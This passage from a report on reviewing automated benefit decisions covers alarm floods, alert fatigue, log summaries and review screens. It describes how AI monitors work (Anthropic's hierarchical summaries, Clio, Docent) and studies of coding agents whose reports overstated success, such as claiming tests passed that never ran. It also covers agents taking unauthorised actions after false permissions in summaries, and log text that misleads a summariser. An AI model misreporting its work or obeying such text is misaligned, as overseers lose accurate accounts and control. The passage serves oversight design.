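The target of 144 a day is one alarm every ten minutes. EEMUA also recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In every industry Matrikon measured, 35% had high priority and a quarter had low. The measured rates are at least 15 years old and come from a vendor, but the gap is so wide that even large errors wouldn't close it. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) has since announced the EEMUA guide's fourth edition.

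Engineers call a burst like the one at Milford Haven an alarm flood. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) defines it as more alarms than an operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target is to spend less than 1% of the time in a flood, or under about 1.7 hours a week.

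These limits don't transfer directly to a decision log, though the remedies transfer better. An operator has to respond while the plant is running, whereas a reviewer can leave a flag until the next morning. A burst of flags can still do damage if the team rushes to clear the queue or lets the oldest items expire.

**Removing alarms.** A few alarms often produce most of the activity. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms accounted for 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The average alarm rate fell by 26%, and the number of alarms that stayed on fell from 30 to eight. HSE advises that every alarm should have a defined response. A benefits office could apply the same test to its flags, and leave information in the log unflagged if it doesn't require the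 reviewer to do anything.

**Stopping repeats.** An alarm that sounds at 100 degrees and clears at 99.9 may sound dozens of times as the temperature wavers. Engineers can add a deadband, so that the alarm clears only below 95, or a delay, so that it sounds only after the temperature has stayed high for some time. Similarly, a log flagger might mark a claim once and mark it again only if the claim changes.

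If one outdated rate table produces 600 wrong payments, reviewers need them grouped into one item that names the table and lists the payments, plus enough individual records to confirm the cause. Grouping by the wrong feature can hide a payment among the 600 that is wrong for another reason.

**Suppressing alarms.** Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. Engineers can program the system to silence alarms that mean nothing in certain conditions, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone switched off on purpose.

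Suppression is useful, but people seldom revisit what they have suppressed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alarm. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Many may be justified, but each narrows what the rule can catch. As with shelving, an office can give each exclusion an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone renews it.

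### Alert loads and override rates

Security teams give widely different figures for how many alerts they face. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks), writes that companies receive more than 3,000 a day. Citing a 2025 survey, Fuchs adds that two-thirds of these teams cannot keep up and that many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated. The SANS Institute, which published the paper with sponsorship from the company TandemTrace, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts.

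*From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a much lower figure of roughly 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and close to 1,000 for the largest. It also notes that published counts range from a few hundred to well over ten thousand, and that no standard benchmark exists. At the high end, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these were true attacks, but 49% were correct matches for activity that had a business reason. Better detection would not remove that 49%, because the rules worked as written. Someone would have to tell the system which activity the business allows.

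Teams that don't have time to open every alert miss attacks, however attentive they are. In hospitals, clinicians usually see the alert, which makes it easier to study what they do next. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, software displays a warning, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these warnings and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

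Doctors have little time for each warning. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a hospital system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is less than five seconds per alert, enough to recognise a familiar message and dismiss it but rarely enough to check a patient's history.

A high override rate can be right. Pharmaceutical Press describes a study of an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically appropriate. Doctors overrode more than 90% of the alerts, about as many as they should have. At the middle setting in the running example, perfect reviewers would dismiss 1,560 of the 1,700 flags, or 92%. If a manager mistook this for carelessness and pressed them to accept more flags, they would make more mistakes.

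Overriding an alert does harm when the alert was right, and studies disagree about how often that happens. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The range probably reflects different definitions as well as different hospitals. Only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients.

### Whether false alarms make people miss true ones

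A common explanation for high override rates is that people stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Laboratory experiments offer some support. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises several in which researchers told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. People responded to about that share of the alarms. When they had too little information to check the alarms, they tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them.

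This habit would make a team searching for rare errors miss most of them. If reviewers acted on 8.2% of the flags because 8.2% are correct, and picked them without looking at the records, they would find about 12 of the 140 errors. Reviewers who can check each flag against the record should do far better, so each flag needs to come with its evidence.

Layman and Roden tested people who did have such evidence. They recruited volunteers at a university from computing mailing lists, security courses and the IT security office. The volunteers judged simulated alarms about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in from two distant cities within a short time. They could consult travel times and guidance on how to spot false alarms. Each person judged 50 alarms, and the analysis covered 51 people. Half of the alarms were false in one group, and 86% were false in the other.

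| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms recognised (median) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of true alarms recognised (mean) | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Precision of the alarms they passed on (median) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Precision of the alarms they passed on (mean) | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Minutes for the whole task (median) | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The group with more false alarms did not recognise significantly fewer true alarms. It also took about 40% longer, whereas people who had stopped paying attention would probably have been faster.

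Precision fell mostly because the second group had more false alarms, and so more chances to pass one on by mistake, rather than because its judgement was worse. The means for the first group imply that it passed on 78% of true alarms and about 20% of false ones. If the second group had judged its 7 true and 43 false alarms at those rates, it would have passed on about 5.5 true and 8.4 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.40. Its actual mean was 0.42. Both groups also judged about three-quarters of their alarms correctly.

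The experiment can't rule out alert fatigue. The second group had only seven true alarms per person, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline, and the mean did fall from 0.78 to 0.69. The session took about an hour, while fatigue may take weeks to develop. Layman and Roden also cite an earlier experiment in which people missed more when 99% of cases were harmless. In the running example, 85% of flags are false at the strict setting, close to the 86% in this test, but nearly 97% are false at the loose setting.

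Evidence from hospitals is hard to interpret because alerts differ in more than number. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports a British study in which nurses who saw more than 20 alerts a shift described a larger loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who saw fewer than 10. The nurses reported their own vigilance, and busier wards may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses.

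Repeated alerts raise a similar problem. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that clinicians became more likely to override an alert with each additional alert they received. Fatigue could explain this, but many of the alerts were for refills of painkillers that the patient had already taken without trouble, so the doctor had good reason to override them. The study suggests letting doctors "snooze" such an alert for a year.

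Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which it measured by the number of alerts. They point out that if general fatigue caused overrides, people should override all kinds of alerts at similar rates, and they cite a study in which rates varied widely by type. Warnings about drug interactions had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate, so doctors may have misjudged those warnings in particular. Reducing the total number of alerts might therefore help less than making the dangerous interactions clearer.

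Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as workload. Nobody has yet validated this measure. An office could try it by keeping the threshold fixed for several months and tracking how often reviewers recognise a flagged record that is truly wrong. If they did so less often while the records stayed equally hard, that would be better evidence of fatigue than any override rate.

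## What a summary must keep

In the running example, a reviewer has about five minutes for each flagged record. That is enough time to read a claim form but not a long agent trace, so the reviewer will usually judge a trace by its summary. People will see most unflagged records only as part of a summary that covers thousands of them.

A reviewer can compare a false statement in a summary with the log, but a missing fact leaves no words to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Omissions are also the most frequent failure when language models summarise patients' records, according to *OmitEHR* (2026). Two clinicians checked possible omissions that a program had found in summaries of 25 hospital admissions. Each summary had, on average, 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions that at least one of the clinicians confirmed.

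### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. If a user asks Claude to click a button on a website, the user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A single interaction can't show which. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how the company looks for such patterns:

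1. A language model reads one interaction, meaning a prompt and Claude's response. This may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and the model reduces it to a few hundred. It fills in a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used.
2. The model reads hundreds of these short summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a second summary that breaks down the types of use and analyses possible harms.
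3. In the second summary, the model cites representative interactions, so that a person can open them and check its conclusions.
4. The model also assigns a harm tier, using definitions and examples in its instructions. Staff use the tiers to decide what to read.

The instructions tell the model to flag plainly harmful use even if it fits none of the definitions. For example, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the definitions didn't mention. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms could easily have missed them.

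Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which uses the system, compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. Some interactions came from real users and others from colleagues deliberately testing the defences. The raters judged whether each summary was accurate, with nothing invented, and whether it was complete. They could answer "Yes", "Mostly" (minor deficiencies), "Partially" (major deficiencies) or "No". Counting "Yes" and "Mostly" together, 96% of the summaries were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough.

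Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) wrote the summaries, so current models may well do better. But the raters judged only whether a summary was good enough to reveal misuse, which is an easier test than whether it would reveal a wrong benefit decision. Under the raters' test, a ten-dollar discrepancy could pass as a minor deficiency.

Even at the same rates, an office that summarised 100,000 decisions a week would get 2,000 summaries with major gaps, ten times the number of seriously wrong decisions. If the gaps were spread evenly, they would affect only about four of the 200 seriously wrong decisions. They would probably affect more, because unusual cases are harder both to decide and to summarise.

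Summaries of a user's overall activity are harder to test because they contain more inference. The Safeguards team read each summary and, if it seemed to show misuse, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues call these summaries highly reliable. But the procedure mainly tests suspicious summaries, because reviewers had no reason to open the underlying interactions if a summary made harmful activity look innocent.

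Each extra layer of summarizing can also add mistakes. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) warn that repeated merging can amplify statements that the source doesn't support. They got better results on legal and narrative texts when they gave the model relevant source passages again during merging. A benefits office could do the same for its most serious cases.

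### What agents leave out of their own reports

Many agents end a task with a report on their work, and an office could save money by using it as the summary. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined such reports in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, which the surrounding software recorded independently of anything the agents wrote.

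The omission rate is the share of logged actions that a summary does not mention:

omission rate = 1 − (logged actions mentioned ÷ all logged actions)

In the 5,115 sessions with a usable log and report, the report omitted an average of 90.6% of the actions.

A high omission rate is partly unavoidable, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions would omit at least 93% of them. This rule makes reports look worse than they are, since "I edited all twelve files" counts as a mention of one edit. However, a model that helped with the matching was lenient, which lowered the measured omission rate.

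Another test measured how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model read the report and listed the actions it implied, using six categories such as reading, writing and running commands. Compared with the real log, the lists had an average F1 score of 0.202. Length again explains much of this. A reader who correctly listed four of 59 actions and nothing else would score 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13, close to the median score of 0.14.

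A report that omitted more than usual was only a weak sign that developers would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where they did, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for session and report length.

The more troubling result comes from comparing each report with the agent's stated plan and its log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated the share of a report's steps that appeared in the same order in the plan, then subtracted the share that appeared in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It does only the first two but reports all three. All three reported steps are in the plan and two are in the log, so the difference is 1 − 2/3, or about +0.33.

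Across 2,327 sessions, the median difference was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan relative to the log, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. The measure is coarse because most reports contain few claims, and it can't show why this pattern occurs. Still, it suggests that an agent's report is least useful to a reviewer when the agent has departed from its plan.

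To estimate how many claims were true, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used a language model to judge whether the log supported each one. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of these claims, and the human coder accepted 36%. In 37 cases the model accepted a claim that the coder rejected, and in seven it rejected a claim that the coder accepted. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The 99 were claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle, so 36% is not an estimate for agents' claims in general.

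In one rejected case, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log contained only searches through the test files. In another, it reported creating a pull request, but had only inspected existing material.

The omission rate treats an unreported routine file search the same as an unreported database deletion. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the content of agents' reports instead. They wrote 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, on topics such as failures, decisions and remaining risks. A language model answering from the full record scored 92.7%, and one answering from only the agents' reports scored 52.0%. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could have supplied most of the missing facts.

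Two people examined a sample of the facts that readers couldn't recover from the reports. By their estimates, the reports had mentioned 55% to 59% of these facts, but with too little detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention of a fact made no measurable difference. Adding evidence raised the score by 19 points compared with a bare mention, but the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose the evidence.

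Choosing better content improves a summary without making it longer. When a model with the full record rewrote a set of reports at about the same length, the score rose from 67% to 75%. The gain is useful, but a reviewer would still need the log for a good deal of information.

### A summary that hides an error

In another invented case, the benefits office asks an agent to raise the housing payments of twelve tenants at Mill House, where rents went up on 1 March. An office rule allows a letter to go to a tenant only after the payment system accepts the new amount.

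| | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up claims at Mill House | 12 claims |
| 2 | Read the landlord's list of new rents | 11 rents, none for flat 7 |
| 3 | Search the mailbox for flat 7's new rent | No results |
| 4 | Calculate payments, using a 5% rise for flat 7 | 12 amounts |
| 5 | Check the payment file | "Format valid" |
| 6 | Send the file to the payment system | Timed out |
| 7 | Send the file again | 11 accepted, flat 3 rejected: "claim locked" |
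| 8 | Write letters | 12 letters |
| 9 | Post letters | 12 posted |
| 10 | Close the task | Closed |

A fluent summary might read:

> The agent recalculated housing payments at Mill House after the March rent increase. It validated the payment file, fixed a temporary connection problem and notified all twelve tenants by letter.

Every statement in the summary has some basis in the log, but the tenant of flat 3 now has a letter promising a payment that the payment system rejected, and flat 7's payment was based on a guess.

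The summary mentions actions 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, so its omission rate is 50%, far lower than the average in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study. The sentence "The system rejected flat 3's increase, but the tenant got a letter promising it" would be much more useful to a reviewer, even though it mentions only two actions and has an omission rate of 80%.

### What to keep, and why

A summary should keep a fact if a reviewer who didn't know it might approve a wrong decision or fail to repair one. This is a better test than the number of actions. The summary can omit the landlord's eleven ordinary rents, since a reviewer can look them up if something else seems wrong. Nine kinds of information pass the test.

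Irreversible actions limit what review can still achieve. The office can correct flat 7's payment tomorrow, but it can't unsend a letter. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step also limits every later correction. Such actions are rare enough for a summary to list in full. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found commands that typically can't be undone, such as forced deletions, in 0.3% of tool calls. At that rate, sessions of 59 actions would average about one such command every five or six sessions.

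A summary must keep failures and retries because a failed action may have partly worked. If the payment system processed the first file before the connection timed out, the second attempt could have paid eleven tenants twice. If the summary only reads "Resolved a temporary connection problem", the reviewer has no reason to check for duplicate payments.

A summary must keep searches that found nothing, even though they look easy to cut. In the Mill House log, the agent guessed the rent because its mailbox search came back empty. The empty result may also point to a different fault, such as a search of the wrong mailbox.

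Assumptions are harder to retain because, as *Designing for Doubt* observes, an agent usually doesn't say when it fills a gap with one. The summariser can sometimes infer an assumption by looking for a value with no source, such as the 5% rise, which appears in action 4 but in none of the earlier results. Listing assumptions alone probably won't be enough. In a user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found errors faster with a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

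To report departures from plan or policy, the summariser needs the plan and the rules as well as the log. Posting twelve letters, for example, looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the office's rule. Permissions can also change during a task. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examines summaries that agents write to continue a long task after discarding its history. One summary recorded a colleague's approval for a renaming, although the colleague had already withdrawn that approval. The summariser should therefore take permissions from the system that records them.

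A summary that reports success should also include the action that verified it and what that action covered. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports by coding agents. They also classified 339 faulty claims from cases where a user objected and the agent admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69% overstated the agent's success.

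Many of those agents had done real work and run real checks. One passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" when the health check applied to the previous version. At Mill House, "Format valid" means only that the payment system can read the file, not that the amounts are right. If no action verified a claim, the summary should mark it as unverified.

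A summary should give each count with its total. If it shortens "11 of 12 accepted" to "payments updated", the reviewer won't know to look for the twelfth payment. Language models tend to drop such details. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) describes how they turn findings about a stated number of people into general claims. They also miscount, so ordinary software should do the counting. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added four tasks to a list of six and reported a total of 14.

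Models tend to remove expressions of uncertainty when they rewrite text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite sentences from research and radiology reports. Most made statements more certain one and a half to two times as often as they made them less certain. One Claude model made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The study tested single sentences, not summaries of logs, but a system that summarises its own summaries also rewrites the same material repeatedly.

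Putting uncertainty in a labelled field can help it survive summarization. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) had two models compress notes that expressed the same uncertainty either in a labelled field, such as "certainty: unverified", or in a bracketed remark. One model kept the uncertainty in 30% of cases when it was labelled and 14% when it was bracketed, and the other kept it in 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help. Kwon set extremely tight limits, as low as 12 words for eight notes, so a normal summary should lose less. Even so, it is safest to store the certainty in a separate field that later models can't rewrite.

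Finally, every statement needs a pointer to its source records. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces failed agent runs, including one in which a summary gave a person's total as $531. The transactions showed a different amount, but the agent used the wrong figure in its final answer. A pointer to the transactions would have let anyone check the total.

Software should attach the pointers, because a model can cite a record that doesn't support its statement or doesn't exist. A summary of 1,000 decisions should link to a stored list of all 1,000. A few representative examples, like those in Anthropic's system, help a reviewer understand a pattern, but the office needs the whole list to find everyone affected.

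Applied to Mill House, these requirements give the following summary:

| Field | Content | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 11 of 12 payments accepted; flat 3 rejected because of a lock on the claim | 7 |
| Irreversible | 12 letters posted, including flat 3's | 9 |
| Departure from rule | Flat 3's letter went out without an accepted payment | 7, 9 |
| Assumption | Flat 7's rent rose by 5% | 4 |
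| Not found | Flat 7's new rent, in the landlord's list or the mailbox | 2, 3 |
| Failure and retry | First attempt timed out; second attempt partly succeeded | 6, 7 |
| Verification | File format only; no check of the amounts | 5 |
| Uncertain | Flat 7's correct payment; whether the first attempt also paid anyone | 4, 6 |

This summary is about three times as long as the fluent version, but a reviewer can read it in roughly half a minute. Most runs would have little to report, and many fields would contain only "none". The office should reserve that word for cases where the summariser checked and found nothing. If the summariser had no access to the office's rules, for example, the entry for departures should be "not checked".

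### Averages and hidden groups

A summary of many decisions can give correct totals and still hide a group that the system treats badly. In the running example, 200 of 100,000 decisions are seriously wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the claims include foreign-language documents, and 80 of the errors are among them.

| Claims | Total | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With foreign-language documents | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
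| All others | 99,000 | 120 | 0.12% |
| Total | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |

A manager who sees only the total learns that 99.8% of decisions are sound, but not that one in twelve or thirteen people in the smaller group receives a seriously wrong decision. A sudden change would also be hard to see in the total. If the group's errors had doubled from 40 to 80 in a week, the overall error rate would have risen only from 0.16% to 0.20%.

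The office wouldn't know these error rates, because it hasn't read most of the records. Without reading more of them, it can still calculate how often the system refuses each group's claims, or how often staff reverse the system's decisions. The groups should include technical ones, such as claims decided by one server or one version of the rules.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes a real system with this problem. The department, which runs Britain's benefits system, uses a model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances (early payments to people claiming Universal Credit). An official reviews each flagged request. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud.

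The breakdown by age is less reassuring. The model flagged requests from people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, and officials were 0.58 times as likely to find those flags correct. If the model flagged 10 of every 1,000 requests from the younger group and half of those flags were correct, it would flag 28 of every 1,000 from the older group. About 20 of those 28 flags would be wrong, four times as many as in the younger group.

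The delay was short, typically one day for flagged requests that officials approved. The department judged the concern about discrimination to be minimal but decided to retrain the model.

The department could measure only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. A summary of such a system should list the other characteristics as unmeasured, because a reader could otherwise take their absence to mean that the department had found no difference.

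A summary should show the count beside each rate, because rates for small groups can mislead. The model flagged people aged 66 and over at 49 times the comparison rate, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, and the department advises caution about the result. An office that tests 100 groups at the usual 5% level can also expect about five to look unusual by chance, so an odd result is a reason to read some of that group's records before drawing conclusions.

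### Text that misleads the summariser

Logs contain text from many sources, including claimants, outside websites and the agent itself. A model that summarises a log reads all of this text along with its own instructions, and may treat a sentence in a record as an instruction or an established fact. Someone may have written the sentence to cause this, but an honest mistake can have the same effect.

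Chu's experiments show how a mistaken summary can influence the next model that reads it. Two small models carried out invented office and coding tasks, with no attacker involved. Checks confirmed a false statement of permission in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, and may have missed some. Chu then restarted the agents from the same point with either the original summary or a copy with neutral text in place of the false permission. Agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original and 7 of 120 with the edited copy. In a later set of runs, they did so in 17 of 48 with the original and 11 of 48 with the edited copy. Chu decided to pool the first results only after seeing them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. False statements of restrictions had no clear effect in the main planned test.

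The next reader of a summary in a review system may be a model that combines summaries or selects which records people see, so several jobs should be separate.

The agent that did the work should not write the summary that reviewers rely on. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends checking an action with evidence that is sufficiently independent of whoever took it. The summariser should therefore work from the tool calls and results, and label anything that comes only from the agent's report. As with scanners, it is safer to use a different model from the agent's, though a misleading input, such as a letter, can still fool both models.

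The summariser should not be able to change decisions, send messages or clear flags. Then, if a record misleads it, the only result is a bad summary. Rules and scanners should search the full records, so that no case is dropped from the queue because its summary is reassuring. Ordinary software can copy error codes, amounts and irreversible actions straight into their fields, which prevents the wording of a claimant's letter from altering them.

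Anthropic keeps its summariser's exact instructions secret to make attacks harder. An office could do this too, but secrecy won't protect it against accidental errors or an attacker who guesses well. The office will still need to compare some summaries with the full log, including summaries that raise no concerns.

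## Arranging the review screen

The benefits office now has a full log, flags and summaries. A reviewer sees them on a screen, first in a queue of waiting cases and then in a single open case. The reviewer uses the queue to choose what to read and the open case to judge whether the system was right, so the two views need different designs.

### Overview first, then detail

Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, gave the best-known rule for displaying a large collection: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." He had rediscovered it in one project after another, so it rests on design experience rather than an experiment, and he calls it only a starting point.

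In the running example, the overview would show the week's 100,000 decisions as counts by outcome, type of claim and rule version. A reviewer who noticed an unusual number of refused housing claims could zoom in on them, filter out those decided under the old rules, and open a few of the rest. Shneiderman wanted filters to update the display within a tenth of a second, even with tens of thousands of items. The small table of searchable fields makes that speed practical.

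He adds three tasks that matter just as much in a log. Users need to see how items relate, for example by jumping from one suspicious payment to every other payment into the same account. They need a history of their searches so they can retrace or refine them. They also need to extract sets of records. For example, a reviewer who has found everyone underpaid because of an outdated rate table needs to give the list to the staff who make the repayments.

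Every filter hides records, and people easily forget that one is on. A line such as "Showing 412 of 100,000" takes up almost no space and should stay at the top of the list.

### Clio and Docent

Counts help only with categories that someone chose in advance. Anthropic built Clio, a system for studying how people use its Claude models, to find categories in the text itself. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

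1. Software and a language model extract attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, language and length.
2. Software turns each topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then sorts the embeddings into clusters.
3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. Software and a model arrange the clusters, which can number thousands, under a few dozen broad headings.

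An analyst sees these headings as a tree beside a zoomable map, and can colour or sort the clusters by another attribute, such as the share of requests Claude refused. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the correct category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. Long agent traces would cost more, but an office could probably afford a weekly run.

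Clusters can expose problems that no single record shows. Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found coordinated abuse, and removed the accounts.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes made by its safety classifiers. A model gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless requests for résumé help and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

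Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the truth, so this comparison can't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share. A benefits office could use a more independent measure by plotting, for each cluster of claims, the share flagged against the share of decisions overturned on appeal. A cluster with few flags and many successful appeals would deserve a closer look, though many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

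Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case. In the running example, Clio might group the 1,000 claims with foreign-language documents, where 80 of the errors are, but it would be very unlikely to find the one address that the agent gave to the wrong person.

Transluce, which makes tools for analysing AI systems, built Docent to search collections of agent traces. In an early demonstration, Docent showed that agents in a cybersecurity test were trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, so anyone who had looked only at the original scores would have underestimated the model.

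A Docent user puts a question to a coding agent, which writes a plan for answering it. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two kinds of step. A query step selects, groups or counts records by a fixed rule. A reading step gives the selected material to a language model with a written question. To find out why housing tasks go wrong, the benefits office might use this plan:

1. A query selects the week's housing traces.
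2. A model reads each trace and describes any value that the agent used without a source.
3. Another query gathers the descriptions.
4. A model sorts them by cause.

The user can require approval before each reading step runs. According to Transluce's *Reading Steps*, the screen shows the full prompt for each step and a table with one row per result. A model's explanation can cite specific passages of a trace. Transluce says the final report cites every run behind each claim, so a reader can check the claim that "nine tasks used an estimated rent" by opening those nine tasks.

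A step can cite only what it received directly, so in the plan above, the model that sorts the descriptions can cite them but not the traces. A reader has to follow the plan back to reach the original passage. Docent also hides metadata from the reading model by default. If the rule version is stored there, a model used to find the cause of an error won't receive the version unless someone adds the field.

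Transluce's *Best Practices* warns that a model asked to compare two traces will probably report a difference even if there isn't a valid one. It suggests having the model measure each trace separately and having the reviewer compare the results. An office should check that a new version made more errors before asking why it did.

### Building the queue

Clio and Docent suit an analyst who starts with a question. Most reviewers instead work through a queue, and they see little of how the software assembles it.

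Ranking by expected harm puts doubtful records that could do the most harm near the top. The screen should also take the next deadline into account. If two payments are equally doubtful, but one goes out on Friday and the other went out last week, the reviewer should open Friday's first.

Near-duplicates, like the 600 payments that used an outdated rate table, should share one item. But finding the expected fault in ten randomly chosen payments doesn't show that the rest have only that fault. If 30 of the 600 were wrong for another reason, a sample of ten would miss all 30 about 60% of the time. Software can recalculate all 600 payments with the correct rates and return any that still don't match to the queue as separate items. The group's item should show the rule that formed it, so a reviewer can see when the rule has grouped unrelated cases.

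Each flag should come with a reason that the reviewer can check. If the screen shows only "Risk score 0.87", the reviewer can agree or disagree but can't check why the record was flagged. For a fixed rule, the screen should show the two conflicting values, such as a payment of $100.47 and a benefit of $90.47. For an outlier, it should show the usual range for similar claims. It should show the passage that triggered a language-model scanner's flag, and the list of linked records for a pattern across records.

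hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) offers practical advice for teams that test language-model products. It suggests displaying an email as an email and code as code, folding away minor details, and providing keyboard shortcuts. It also recommends a progress count, such as "Trace 45 of 100", to encourage reviewers to finish.

A progress count can suggest that the team has checked the whole decision log. When the benefits team finishes its reviews for the week, the counter shows "2,000 of 2,000", but 98,000 records remain unread and roughly 60 of them contain serious errors. The screen should therefore show the number of unread records beside the progress count, and shouldn't display "All clear" when the queue is empty.

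### What ranking does to judgement

A reviewer who sees a record near the top of a queue knows that a machine found it suspicious. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) studied how list order affected 23 fingerprint examiners. When police find a mark at a crime scene, software searches a database and gives the examiner a ranked list of similar prints. The researchers added altered lists of 10 or 20 candidates to the examiners' normal work without their knowledge. Some lists had the true match at or near the top, some had it at or near the bottom, and most had no match.

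The position of the true match in the list affected whether fingerprint examiners missed it, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. When they picked a wrong print, it was more likely to come from the top of the list, even if the true match was further down. Changing the numerical scores beside the prints had no such effect. Hiding the machine's scores may therefore do little good if the prints are still sorted by score.

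How a reviewer judges a record can also depend on the records shown around it. Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, had people judge whether documents were relevant to a topic. Participants judged the same documents relevant 54% of the time when they were mixed with randomly chosen or borderline documents, and 42% of the time when they were mixed with documents that a program had picked as likely to be relevant. Perhaps a moderately relevant document seems less relevant beside highly relevant ones. Similarly, a reviewer who has just seen ten $3,000 errors may let a $30 error pass.

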